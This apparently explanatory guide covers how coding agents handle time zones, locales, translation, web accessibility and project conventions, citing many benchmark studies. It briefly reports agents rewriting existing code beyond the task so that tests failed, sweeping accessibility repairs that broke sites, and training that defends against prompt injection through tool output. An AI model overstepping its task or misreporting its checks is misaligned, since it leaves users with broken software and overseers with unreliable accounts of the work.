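Time zones need a similar rule, but it differs for past and future events. Programs should store the time of a past event, such as a payment, in UTC, the world's reference time, which does not shift for daylight saving. When clocks in Berlin go back in October, the hour from two to three happens twice, so two payments made an hour apart can both have a local time of 02:30 but different UTC times.

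Storing future appointments in UTC can go wrong because governments change their time zone rules. *Storing date, time, and timezone for future events*, a post on the blog Coffee on the Keyboard, gives the example of Chile, which abolished its clock changes in 2015. Suppose a dentist in Santiago had already booked a patient for 10:00 that July. Under the old rules, Chile would have been four hours behind UTC, so the software stored 14:00 UTC. But when July came, Chile was only three hours behind, and the software showed the appointment at 11:00.

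The remedy is to store "10:00" with the zone's name, here America/Santiago, and to calculate the UTC time from up-to-date rules when the program needs it. A fixed offset such as "four hours behind" isn't enough, because the offset is what changed.

This works for a dentist appointment because everyone involved is in the same place. A video call between Santiago and Berlin is harder. *Best practices*, from the calendar software industry group CalConnect, treats such a meeting as an agreement on a common UTC time. If time zone rules change, it recommends always rescheduling so that everyone can check whether they are still free. The storage format can't determine the new time, but software that also stores the original UTC offset can detect when people need to choose one.

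The offset also shows which moment is meant when a local time occurs twice. *A syntax proposal* (2021), a message in an internet standards discussion, notes that a local time with only a zone can be ambiguous, as 02:30 is on the night the clocks go back. When the clocks go forward in Berlin on 28 March 2027, 02:30 will not exist. *ev-flow* (2026), a program that generates artificial data on electric car charging, rejects both kinds of time with an error instead of guessing. An error message is enough here too, because few shops take bookings at that hour.

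Some dates have no time zone. W3C's *FloatingTime* gives a publication date as an example, and a birthday is another. JavaScript reads the text "2026-04-03" as midnight UTC, when it is still the evening of 2 April in New York, so a program that converts it to local time will show American users the wrong day. The agent should store such dates without a time or time zone.

These mistakes are common in ordinary software. *It's About Time* (Tiwari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied 151 date and time bugs in open-source Python projects and found that time zones were the largest cause. Many bugs came from misunderstanding a library's defaults, and most took only a few lines to fix. The study doesn't separate out code written by AI.

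Agents should also leave clock arithmetic to a library. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) asked language models questions such as what comes one minute after 1:59 on the night the clocks go forward (the answer is 3:00). On 500 realistically worded questions, GPT-5-nano got 73.2% right and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got 57.8%. Both are small models well behind the current best. They also had to answer directly, while a coding agent can run a library function, so these scores don't predict how often its programs fail.

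### Preparing for translation

Preparing software for translation is separate from translating it, and mostly means keeping text out of the code. The programmer gives a label such as "Total" a name in the code and keeps its wording in a separate file for each language. Plurals also need care. Putting "items" after a number works in English for every number except one, but Polish and Arabic have more plural forms. CLDR contains the rules for them.

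In a small script, all this is unwanted work. If the manager asks for a script that renames last year's invoices, a translation file would only make it longer and harder to change. The script should still handle a customer name like Müller, because it has to rename the files correctly.

The choice is less clear for the German quote calculator. It has a dozen labels in one language, so the agent can write them directly into the page, and someone can move them into translation files in an hour if the shop expands to France. But if the site already keeps its text in translation files, the agent should put the new labels there too, to follow the project's convention.

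Translation is a feature, so the agent should normally wait for someone to request it. An exception is a site that already exists in German and French, where adding a calculator with only German labels would leave the French page half finished. The agent can draft the French labels, but it should tell the manager that it did, because the manager may not read French well enough to notice a mistake.

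### The language of the request is weak evidence

Many programmers write to agents in English out of habit, so a request in English doesn't mean the software's users speak English or live in America. LILT (2026), the company behind Terminal-Bench-LILT, notes that a developer may write the prompt in English while the program has to process Arabic or Japanese text.

The language of a specification is sometimes also the right language for the interface. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a Romanian primary school teacher who wrote a specification in Romanian for an app that manages school trips. The app had a Romanian interface, which was right because the teacher's colleagues would use it. Romanian labels would have been wrong if a Romanian developer had written the same specification for a customer in Ireland.

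For an existing shop, the site is much better evidence. Its pages show which language to use, its checkout shows the currency and tax rate, and its addresses show the country. The agent should follow these for the calculator's labels and formats, but reply to the manager in the language of the request. Code comments should be in the same language as the existing comments.

If there is no site yet and the request is in English, the agent still doesn't know the country. It already needs the country for the tax rule, so one question covers both the tax rule and the locale. If nobody is available to answer, the agent can choose a locale, keep it in one clearly named setting, and tell the manager what it chose.

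### Do models assume the United States?

There is good evidence that language models lean towards American answers, though it comes from questions rather than code. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages without naming a country. The questions covered conventions such as the usual date format, the time zone and the national currency. The models included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. When the question was not in English, 50% of replies gave the American answer. Chance overlap, such as two countries having the same drinking age, would account for 26%.

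Questions about the state and country, which include currency and time zone, had the largest gap, with 41% against an expected 10%. Still, the headline figure overstates the problem for software. The most common pattern, in 17.5% of replies, was to give the correct local answer and add the American one. American facts completely replaced the local ones in 6.5%. A chatbot can list several date formats, but a program has to pick one, and the study doesn't show which a model would pick.

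Requests in English may be riskier. Among English-speaking countries, the models favoured the United States and under-represented Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. A shop manager in Sydney who writes in English gives the agent no hint that dates should start with the day.

An earlier study, *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025), found that when nobody specified a currency, models gave sums of money in US dollars 80% of the time and in the local currency 17% of the time. They gave weights in the units used by the country in question. The bias towards American conventions therefore varies by subject, and currency seems to be one of the worse cases.

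Stating the locale should help, but it doesn't remove the problem entirely. Kaye found that putting the rules for numbers, dates and times in the prompt made five small models more accurate, though the task was translation. When Mor-Lan and colleagues named the country in the question, the more accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were American answers.

### How well agents handle local rules in code

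Terminal-Bench-LILT comes closest to measuring this in working software. It has 300 tasks, 30 in each of ten languages. Native-speaking programmers wrote most of them, based on problems a local developer could plausibly meet. The requests leave out knowledge such a developer would take for granted, and hidden tests check for it. One task is to count each letter in a Czech text, but the request doesn't list the alphabet's 42 letters.

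In August 2026, GPT-5.5 passed 63.1% of attempts, Gemini 3.5 Flash 61.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 60.2%. GPT-5.4 passed 31.2%, about half the score of the version that followed it. The top three models passed 60% to 64% on the 52 tasks covering topics such as plurals, number formats and right-to-left text. They did worst on text-handling tasks, which include the Turkish duplicate accounts, passing 53% to 56%.

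Kim and colleagues also gave the top three models English translations of the German, Hindi and Chinese requests. Pass rates changed by at most seven points and stayed between about 50% and 60%. Evidently, the models understood the requests but struggled with the local rules.

Many of the benchmark's tasks are much harder than writing a decimal comma, and the task writers had to prove that they could design problems that challenge language models. The 37% failure rate therefore doesn't measure how often agents get ordinary date or number formats wrong. The requests also usually make the country obvious, so the benchmark tests whether an agent can apply Turkish or Czech rules but hardly tests whether it would notice that it needs them. LILT sells language data to AI developers, which gives it a commercial interest in showing that models fall short.

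There is still no count of locale and time-zone defects in the code that agents write for everyday requests. In *Testing Internationalization*, Jiao calls hard-coded English text and date formats that ignore the locale "standard AI output". This fits the studies of American defaults, but Jiao's company sells testing tools and the article gives no figures.

Agents can catch many of these defects themselves by rerunning their tests with German settings and Berlin time, which takes seconds. The machines where they run code often use English settings and UTC, so a program that relies on those defaults will pass its tests there and fail in a German shop. For the calculator, the agent only needs to enter "12,40" and "1.234,50", save a quote dated 3 April, and check that both amounts and the date come back unchanged.

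## Should it build in accessibility that nobody asked for?

A calculator that reads "12,40" correctly can still be useless to a blind employee. Suppose the agent makes the "Calculate" button from a plain coloured box that responds to mouse clicks. It looks like a button, but a screen reader doesn't announce it as one, and the Tab key, which moves between controls, skips it. A manager who uses a mouse wouldn't notice the problem.

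Much of accessibility takes no extra work, so a coding agent should include it without being asked. For example, a real HTML button takes no longer to write than a clickable div. Other parts change how a site looks or depend on what a picture is for, so the agent shouldn't decide on those alone. In 2026, agents still left out many of the easy parts, and when told to fix these omissions, they sometimes broke other things.

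### What accessibility asks of code

The international standard is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which W3C publishes. It consists of testable rules called success criteria, sorted into three levels, and laws usually refer to the middle one, AA. On a page like the calculator, most of the work concerns four things:

- Every field and button needs a label in the code. With one, a screen reader reads out something like "expression, edit text" when the user reaches the input field. Without one, the user may hear only "edit text".
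- Everything that works with a mouse must also work from the keyboard, and the user must be able to see which control is active.
- The code must show the page's structure. A screen reader can jump between headings only if the code marks them as headings, and large bold text alone doesn't count.
- Text must stand out enough from its background for people with poor sight.

Contrast comes down to a formula:

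> contrast ratio = (L₁ + 0.05) ÷ (L₂ + 0.05)

L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, from 0 for black to 1 for white. To find a colour's luminance, a program divides its red, green and blue values by 255, then converts each result from a screen value to an amount of light. For a result c above 0.04045, the conversion is ((c + 0.055) ÷ 1.055)^2.4. For smaller ones, it is c ÷ 12.92. The program then adds the three amounts, giving green the most weight because the eye is most sensitive to it:

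> L = 0.2126 × red + 0.7152 × green + 0.0722 × blue

Black on white has a ratio of 21:1. Level AA requires at least 4.5:1 for ordinary text and 3:1 for large text.

The grey #767676 has a value of 118 for red, green and blue, and a luminance of about 0.1812. Its contrast ratio on a white page is 1.05 ÷ 0.2312, or 4.54, which passes. The next grey, #777777, has a value of 119 and a luminance of about 0.1845, so its ratio is 1.05 ÷ 0.2345, or 4.48, which fails.

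Hardly anyone could tell these two greys apart, so an agent has to calculate the contrast ratio instead of judging it from a screenshot. A count of contrast failures can also lump together text that is one shade too light and text that is barely visible.

Programs can check some of the other rules too. *AccessGuru* (Fathallah, Hernández and Staab, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of fault. Syntactic faults are missing or malformed code, such as an image with no description. Layout faults are visual or structural barriers, such as low contrast. Semantic faults are unhelpful descriptions, such as a photograph described only as "image". Automatic checkers find many syntactic and layout faults but generally miss semantic ones, because they can't check whether a description fits.

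### Ninety websites and no perfect one

"Vibe coding" means describing software to an AI and accepting the result without reading much of the code. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, November 2026) measured how this affects accessibility. Coding agents built 90 websites for the study: 30 course catalogues, 30 meal planners and 30 travel journals with charts. The requests described the features in detail but didn't mention accessibility.

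The agents were Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, and the models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max. The researchers also varied how much reasoning the models did. They tried 22 combinations on each project, running four of the combinations three times each.

An automated script then opened pages and filled in forms on each site, saving snapshots as it went. This matters because some faults appear only after a user does something. Three automatic checkers examined the snapshots, and the researchers merged their reports.

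No site was free of faults. The average site had 80.43 faulty elements, and the range was from 2 to 425. These were the most common problems:

| Problem | Sites affected, out of 90 |
| --- | --- |
| Text with too little contrast | 90 |
| Controls without a proper name or role in the code | 58 |
| Structure or relationships missing from the code | 37 |
| Labels in the code that don't match the visible text | 36 |
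| No language set for the page | 29 |
| Parts that don't work from the keyboard | 22 |

Low contrast affected about 63 elements on the average site. A few shared colours probably caused many of these failures. If an agent picks one pale grey for secondary text, every date, hint and caption on the site will use it, and changing that grey could fix dozens of elements.

The sites otherwise worked well. Eighty of the 90 passed every functional test, so a manager who tried one out would probably have been satisfied.

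Huq and colleagues could read summaries of the models' reasoning in 81 runs, and accessibility came up at least once in 39 of them (48%). Agents spent nearly half of their actions verifying their work, but none ran an accessibility check. More reasoning made no significant difference.

The study also gives each site an accessibility score, which is 100 minus the average of two percentages: the share of page elements with a fault and the share of the testable success criteria that the site broke. The mean score of 88.33 is worse than it sounds. A page can have hundreds of elements, so a site whose only form is unusable could still score above 90.

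Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average score (92.85) and GPT-5.6 Sol the lowest (84.77), a statistically significant difference. The choice of agent made no significant difference. Scores also varied a good deal by chance, with the best and worst of three runs of the same combination differing by 6.60 points on average.

Three blind testers each tried one site from each project, chosen from the higher-scoring ones. Every tester reported at least two problems on every site, and on the meal planner they reported ten, seven and five. They had the least trouble with the travel site, although the checkers had found more faulty elements there (25) than on the planner (15) or the catalogue (6). Contrast faults may explain part of this, because they don't affect someone who can't see the screen. The study had no testers with low vision, who would have noticed these faults most.

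The finding that every combination left faults doesn't depend on how the score works. But the agents always started a new site in React, a common web framework. An agent adding a calculator to an existing online shop might inherit accessible components or inaccessible ones. Stronger models than these four were also on sale by December 2026.

### What happened when agents had instructions

Huq and colleagues then tested whether Skills would help. A Skill is a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load when the task seems to call for it. The researchers chose two from GitHub, one for auditing accessibility in general and one with three scripts that measure contrast. They edited both so that an agent would use them after building a site, without the user having to ask. Agents then rebuilt 24 of the sites with each Skill:

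| Average result | No Skill | General Skill | Contrast Skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accessibility score | 88.06 | 92.13 | 92.56 |
| Elements with too little contrast | 12.53% | 4.60% | 3.98% |
| Functional correctness | 97.44 | 78.43 | 94.27 |
| Runs that included an accessibility check | 0 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 19 of 24 |

Both Skills raised the accessibility score significantly, but neither produced a site without faults. With the general Skill, 19 sites improved and five got worse. The blind testers compared three pairs of sites, and one site in each pair was built with the general Skill. They reported fewer problems with the Skill in five of the nine comparisons, the same number in three, and more in one.

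With the general Skill, functional correctness fell by 19.01 points and the models processed 53% more text. Some sites may have broken completely while others still worked, though the paper reports correctness only as project averages. The average for the eight travel sites fell from 100 to 87.5, as it would if one site broke completely. The average for the eight planners fell to 62.5, which would fit three broken sites and five perfect ones.

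If a few ruined sites caused most of the drop, the agents could have prevented it by rerunning the functional tests after the repairs. The contrast Skill did much less damage, a drop of 3.17 points. Its scripts point to particular colours, and changing a colour is less likely to break a form than rewriting the form's code.

### Does generated code beat human code?

Some earlier studies found that models write more accessible code than people do. *Human or LLM?* (Suh and Malek, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder on ten real web projects. The models summarised pieces of interface code, then separate copies rewrote the code from the summaries, with no mention of accessibility. IBM's checker found faults in 42.5% of the elements that could have them in the human versions, compared with about 35% for either model. A second checker, QualWeb, found faults in 12.5% for people and about 11% for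 the models.

On IBM's checker, more than four fifths of GPT-4o's average lead over human code comes from two of the ten projects. Human code did better in four.

Pages built by people also set a low standard. WebAIM (2025), an accessibility organisation that scans the home pages of a million leading websites each year, found detectable WCAG failures on 94.8% of them. The average page had 51 errors, and the average shopping site had 71. So a model can produce a page with fewer errors than the average human-built one that some people still can't use.

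The average number of accessibility errors per page rose to 56.1 in 2026, according to WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility*. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) notes that the report on the scan behind that figure names AI-assisted coding as a likely contributor. That is hard to confirm, because there is no reliable way to tell whether AI helped build a site, according to HTTP Archive, which tracks how people build websites.

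Asking a model for accessible code doesn't reliably make the code more accessible. In Suh and Malek's tests with IBM's checker, GPT-4o's fault rate was 34.7% when the prompt didn't mention accessibility and 38.6% when it did. Adding examples of good and bad code raised the rate to 44.9%, higher than that of the human code. Giving the model a report on specific faults lowered it to 29.2%, but another checker, QualWeb, showed no such improvement.

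Other studies are more encouraging. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (Aljedaani and Mollik, 2026) reviews 33 papers published up to November 2025. In one of them, two experts rated banking pages by Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4-turbo and found fewer serious problems when the prompt mentioned accessibility. In another, ChatGPT repaired 37 of 39 faults on two airline websites, but when students used it on their own sites, it fixed fewer than half of the faults. The review lists blind, low-vision or deaf participants for only nine of the 33 papers, so most of this evidence can't show whether disabled people found the pages easier to use.

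### Why extra labels can make a page worse

General instructions may backfire partly because models respond by adding ARIA, a set of attributes that describe a page's controls to screen readers and similar software. ARIA is useful where ordinary HTML has no suitable element, but it changes only how a control is described. If the agent adds the ARIA role "button" to its coloured box, a screen reader will announce a button, giving the user a reason to expect that pressing Enter will work, but it still won't do anything.

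An ARIA label can also replace a name that was already correct. On one of the course catalogues in Huq and colleagues' study, a button displayed the site's name, "EpochHistory", but its label in the code was "Go to course catalog". People who control a computer by voice say the words they see, so "click EpochHistory" might not work. With the general Skill, agents in several runs added descriptive labels like this one, which created new mismatches.

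WebAIM's 2025 scan found 57 errors on the average page with ARIA and 27 on the average page without it. WebAIM warns that this doesn't show ARIA caused the errors, since pages that use it tend to be more complex. The scan's menu results are more direct evidence, as 35% of menus built with ARIA created barriers because they lacked other code they needed. Ordinary HTML elements are therefore the better default, because browsers already supply the name, role and keyboard behaviour.

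### What the law requires

Huq and colleagues write that American and European law requires accessibility for "any published website". The law is narrower than that:

| Law | Who must comply | Main exemptions | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Accessibility Act | Businesses that offer consumers certain products and services, including online shops, banking and e-books | Service providers with fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in turnover or assets; changes that would be a disproportionate burden | 28 June 2025 |
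| Americans with Disabilities Act, Title II | State and local governments | Some archived pages, older documents and third-party content | 26 April 2027 or 2028 |
| Americans with Disabilities Act, Title III | Private businesses open to the public | Religious organisations and private clubs | No specific date for websites |

The European Accessibility Act gives some older material and existing contracts more time to comply. The European technical standard that businesses use to show compliance draws on WCAG, though the Act itself doesn't prescribe WCAG by name.

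The US Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gave governments an extra year to meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA. Those serving at least 50,000 people now have until April 2027, and smaller ones and special districts have until April 2028. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *DOJ extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Title II of the ADA*, the department also plans to review the requirements further. The firm advises contractors to keep working towards them in the meantime.

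Private businesses have no equivalent technical rule. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Extends Title II ADA Web Accessibility Rule Compliance Deadlines* (2026) mentions one only as a future possibility. Customers still sue shops over inaccessible websites under the general ban on discrimination, and American courts disagree about whether that ban covers businesses that exist only online.

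If the shop is in Germany, sells to consumers online and has 30 staff, the European Accessibility Act covers its checkout. With six staff and a small turnover, the shop would be exempt. The quote calculator probably falls outside the Act either way, because only staff use it. But employment law in the EU and the United States can require an employer to make reasonable adjustments for a disabled employee, which could include making the calculator work with a screen reader.

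An agent can't determine from the repository how many people the shop employs, so it shouldn't tell the manager that the shop is exempt. It also shouldn't say that the page complies with the law just because a checker found no errors. WebAIM warns that a page without detected errors may still be inaccessible.

### The case for building it in

The law alone therefore can't justify accessibility by default in every case. Two other reasons are stronger for small shops and internal tools. The people who can't use an inaccessible page usually aren't part of the conversation with the agent. And the person making the request may not know to ask for accessibility, so an agent that waits for an instruction will often never get one.

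People also argue that adding accessibility later takes more work. *WebAccessVL* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much work that can be. Fixing a simple web page by hand took 7 to 10 minutes and required someone with an advanced degree in computer science. With detailed instructions about WCAG, GPT-5 cut the average number of faults per page from 5.34 to 1.68. But only 0.5% of its pages looked nearly the same as the hand-repaired versions, which kept the original design. The test is strict, since a small shift in the layout can fail it, but the result suggests that GPT-5 rarely changed only the faulty parts.

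None of these studies compares the work of repairing a page with the work of building the same page properly at the start. The argument for building accessibility in early is most convincing for a page's structure, and weaker for colours, since a developer can darken a grey at any time. Once styles, scripts and tests depend on a coloured box that imitates a button, replacing the box means changing all of them.

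### The objections

The agent should label an input field even if nobody mentioned accessibility, because the label is part of building the field. A switch that changes the whole site to large text is a new feature, so the agent should leave it out unless someone asks.

The fall of 19 points in functional correctness is a more serious objection. Repairs can also damage accessibility. Fathallah and colleagues show a page before and after the AccessGuru tool corrects it. The original has mid-grey body text on an off-white background, with a contrast ratio of about 3.4:1. The corrected version changes the body text to the same off-white as the background, so any text without its own colour becomes invisible. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (August 2026) states that no earlier study of repairs by language models was known to have reported whether the repairs did harm.

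But these cases all involve changing a finished page. Huq and colleagues set both Skills to run after the agent had built the site, so the damage is stronger evidence against late, sweeping repairs than against writing a proper button in the first place. It's unclear whether instructions at the start would work better. In Suh and Malek's tests, such instructions did slightly worse than no instructions, but the models were much older and couldn't run a checker and correct their own work.

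A throwaway prototype, such as a mock-up the manager wants for a meeting this afternoon, doesn't need a full accessibility audit. The agent should still use real buttons and labelled fields, because leaving them out saves no time and prototypes often end up in use. It can say briefly that it hasn't checked the page for accessibility. Almost none of this applies to a script that renames invoices, because it has no page.

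### What to include and what to raise

An agent can do many things unasked because they cost almost nothing and nobody is likely to object. Others affect the shop's appearance, its budget or what it wants to say:

| Part of the page | The agent can do this unasked | Someone should decide this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fields and buttons | Use standard HTML elements, with labels that match the visible text | How to redesign a crowded form whose buttons are too small |
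| Colours | Choose readable colours for new text | Whether to change a brand colour that fails |
| Images | Mark decoration so that screen readers skip it | What a product photograph needs to tell the customer |
| Charts | Give the chart a title and put its figures in a table | Which conclusion a summary should draw from the figures |
| Video | Use a player that works from the keyboard | Who writes and checks the captions |

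For the quote calculator, nearly everything belongs in the middle column. The agent should label the input field in the code and put it in a form with a real button, so that pressing Enter works too. It should show the total in HTML's `output` element, which is meant for the results of calculations. Most screen readers announce changes to that element, so a blind employee hears the new total without searching for it. The agent should also describe errors in words, since someone who can't see red will miss a red border.

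Testing this takes a few minutes. The agent can run an automatic checker, then complete a quote using only the keyboard. If it changes anything as a result, it should repeat the arithmetic tests to confirm that the totals are still correct. In its report to the manager, the agent should name the checks it ran instead of calling the page "fully accessible".

Suppose the shop's site uses the grey #999999 for small text on white, a contrast ratio of 2.85:1. Copying it would match the project but make the calculator hard to read. The agent should use the site's darker main text colour for the calculator, if it meets the standard. It should leave the other pages alone and tell the manager that the grey fails the standard, because changing it would alter the look of the whole shop.

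## How can it find out which conventions a project follows?

The shop's pale grey text is easy to recognise as a convention because it appears on every page. Most conventions are harder to find. An agent adding the quote calculator also has to know where new files go, how the code stores amounts of money, and whether each change needs a log entry. The manager may not know, but the repository usually contains evidence. Agents can still miss it. Zhou and colleagues identified unstated requirements, which include code structure and naming, as the main bottleneck for agents working in real repositories.

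### An order of evidence

An agent can draw on eight kinds of evidence, listed here from strongest to weakest:

| Evidence | Example | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's words | "Round the tax once per quote" | The user made a slip |
| Instruction files | A line in AGENTS.md: "Store money as whole cents" | The code has changed since |
| Formatter and linter settings | Lines of at most 100 characters | Nobody runs the tool any more |
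| Tests | A test that expects 2.49 in tax on 24.85 | Someone copied a wrong result into the test |
| Neighbouring code | The checkout rounds half a cent up | Nobody chose it deliberately |
| The framework's conventions | Page templates go in a particular folder | The project departs from them |
| Law and custom of the field | The tax authority's rounding rule | The agent has the wrong country |
| Habits learned in training | Many Python programs call `round()` | Those programs had other purposes |

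An agent should give evidence more weight if somebody produced it for this work, and if someone would probably have noticed a mistake in it. The manager's request is minutes old and concerns this calculator. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which agents read when they start work, contain rules that somebody wrote for agents, but for tasks in general and perhaps a year ago. Settings and tests cover less, but programs check the code against them. Neighbouring code shows what people did but not why. The people who wrote the framework, the tax law and the training data didn't know about this shop.

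The order is only a starting point. If AGENTS.md limits lines to 80 characters and the formatter allows 100, the agent should follow the formatter, which will rewrite the agent's lines anyway. Law comes late in the order because most choices in a program aren't covered by any law. When a law does apply, it overrides the project's habits. For example, a ban on pre-ticked consent boxes applies even if the project already uses them.

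### Do instruction files help?

Agents load instruction files in different ways. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, OpenCode looks for three file names and uses the first it finds, while Gemini CLI merges files from three places. OpenCode and Mistral Vibe load a subfolder's instruction file only when they open something in that subfolder. Two agents can therefore work on the same repository with different rules. An agent that creates a file in the billing folder without first reading anything there may never see the billing rules.

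Agents consistently follow many of the instructions they load and ignore many others. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) used automatic scripts to check 2,053 instructions against real changes by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. In results from November 2026, median compliance was 100%, so agents followed at least half of the instructions every time. They almost never followed many of the rest, which brought average compliance down to 59.8%.

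Those figures are rough, because only 67 of the 94 scripts the researchers inspected tested the instruction correctly. They also can't show that a file caused the behaviour, since an agent might have done the same without it.

Instruction files don't seem to make agents much better at solving tasks. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (February 2026), Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 138 issues from 12 Python projects. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and model-generated files lowered it by 2%, but both differences could be due to chance. The model-generated files also raised costs by 23%.

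*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) found a similar result with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of runs without an instruction file and 55.6% with one, while GPT-5.5 passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The study had only 17 tasks, so it would have missed even a 30-point effect about four times in ten. The failed attempts still suggest why the files made little difference. In one task, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after the login failed. Knowing more about the project would not have prevented this poor design decision.

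Both studies scored agents by whether the program worked, which is weak evidence of whether they followed conventions. A function runs just as well if its name is in the wrong style. The logs that Gloaguen and colleagues examined are more relevant. Agents used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. General descriptions of the repository did not help agents find the relevant files sooner.

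In *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well agents follow conventions and found a clearer benefit. They built RepoNorm, a program that collects a project's rules and habits and gives them to the agent as a set of pages, and tried it on 121 tasks in October 2026. Agents using DeepSeek V4 Flash met an average of 33.8% of the requirements for things like tests, documentation and style without RepoNorm, and 49.2% with it. They met about 96% of the requirements for the program's behaviour either way. Two other small models also improved most on requirements like tests, documentation and style.

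An instruction file is therefore most useful for things an agent would not otherwise do or easily discover. In Khatri's study, one project's file included a warning that the full test suite took over 20 minutes. On the few tasks from that project, Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times without the warning and 2.44 times with it.

### When the file is out of date

An instruction file can do harm if it isn't updated when the code changes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites research on 441 company repositories, where 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed since they were added.

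Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code followed another. For example, the file might call for printing status messages while the code sent them to a log. In October 2026, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol added features to these projects. Their new code matched the file's convention 90.1% of the time and the existing code's convention 4.2% of the time.

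Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex pointed it out in only two. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's tests then failed.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how each kind of evidence reaches the model. The agent software presents AGENTS.md as instructions, but the code arrives as tool output. AI companies train models to give tool output less authority so that a malicious sentence on a web page can't take control of an agent. The same training leads the agent to follow an outdated line in AGENTS.md instead of the current code.

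One sentence in the user's own instruction file told the agent to follow existing code wherever code and documentation disagree, and to report the disagreement. With that instruction, 91.4% of choices matched the code, and Codex stopped rewriting old files.

The remedy depends on the code being right, which was true by design in these 40 projects. But if a team has just decided to replace printed messages with a log and has updated AGENTS.md before the code, the agent would see the same kind of conflict and should follow the file. The agent can usually distinguish these cases by checking the project's history. If the rule is two years old and someone changed the code last month, the code is the better guide.

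Xu and Wu also distinguish rules from descriptions. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, so the agent can't prove it false by reading existing code. "We use print for progress messages" describes the code, so the agent can check whether it is still true.

An outdated standards file can be worse than none, according to *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, August 2026). Agents always used the better practice when a written standard and the existing code both used it, but 33% of the time when they had only the code to go by. They never used it when the standard called for the worse practice, such as calculating money in binary fractions instead of whole cents.

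The 33% also suggests that agents give neighbouring code too little weight unless they are told to follow it. Xu and Wu's result suggests that they can recognise a convention in the code well enough once told.

### Settings and tests

A formatter rewrites code in a fixed layout, and a linter flags patterns that the project doesn't allow. An agent can run both tools on its new code, so it has little to infer from their settings. It should first try them on the existing files without saving the changes. If the formatter would alter half the project, people have probably stopped using it, and its settings are no more reliable than an old instruction file.

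Tests can reveal conventions that layout tools can't. If a billing test expects 2.49 in tax on 24.85, the agent has good evidence that the shop rounds half a cent up, and the test would fail if someone changed the result. But a test can preserve a mistake if its author ran the program and copied the output.

A change can pass every test and still not follow a project's conventions. In one of He and colleagues' examples, Qwen 3.5 Flash added an option to Jinja, a Python library for filling in page templates. The change passed 171 checks but lacked the changelog entry that Jinja's contributor guide requires. Although that guide was written for people, an agent should treat it much like an instruction file.

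### Learning from neighbouring code

*Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2014) divides conventions into laws, which a project states and enforces, and mores, which emerge from common practice. The paper's program, Naturalize, learned naming and formatting habits from a project's own code. It estimated how probable each name or formatting choice was, given the rest of the project, and suggested more typical alternatives to the improbable ones.

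A reviewer at Microsoft objected to the vague name `res`, and the author changed it to `queryResults`. The tool Naturalize could have proposed a name like that by looking at similar code elsewhere in the project. The researchers behind it sent 18 patches based on its suggestions to five open-source Java projects, which accepted 14. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) describes later programs that learned class names and whole formatting styles in similar ways.

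Naturalize made no suggestion where the code showed no consensus. If some empty functions have a space between their braces and others don't, the project has no convention for that spacing. An agent writing a new function has to choose anyway, but it shouldn't describe its choice as the project's style.

Language models can also look for patterns in how code behaves. RepoNorm found one in Jinja's filters, small functions that transform a value on a page. Two filters that pick an item from a list both returned a special "undefined" value when the list was empty. RepoNorm first guessed that every filter that turns a list into a single value does this. But `sum` returns zero for an empty list and `join` returns empty text, so RepoNorm narrowed the rule to filters that select one of the items, and it held for all five of those.

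RepoNorm labels a habit like this "observed" to distinguish it from what a project requires or recommends. In a sample of the norms it collected, 86% were correct.

These methods work only if the agent reads the code. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), agents given several requests in the same repository read 83.6% of the relevant code on the first request but only 35.4% on the fifth. Giving them the complete source of their earlier work barely helped, so lack of access was not the main problem.

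### Counting what the code does

Suppose the shop's code rounds numbers in ten places, using half to even in nine and half up in one. (The two methods differ only for exact halves.) Based on a simple count, half to even appears to be the convention.

The agent should combine that count with what it expected before it looked, which statisticians call a prior. Tax authorities commonly round half up, so suppose the prior is worth four observations, three for half up and one for half to even. The agent then adds the real observations:

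> estimate for half to even = (1 + 9) ÷ (4 + 10) = 10 ÷ 14 ≈ 71%

The ten calls have raised the estimate from 25% to 71%. A single call that rounds half to even would have raised it only to (1 + 1) ÷ (4 + 1), or 40%, so one example isn't enough to outweigh the prior. If 90 out of 100 calls rounded that way, the estimate would be 87.5%, and the prior would hardly affect it.

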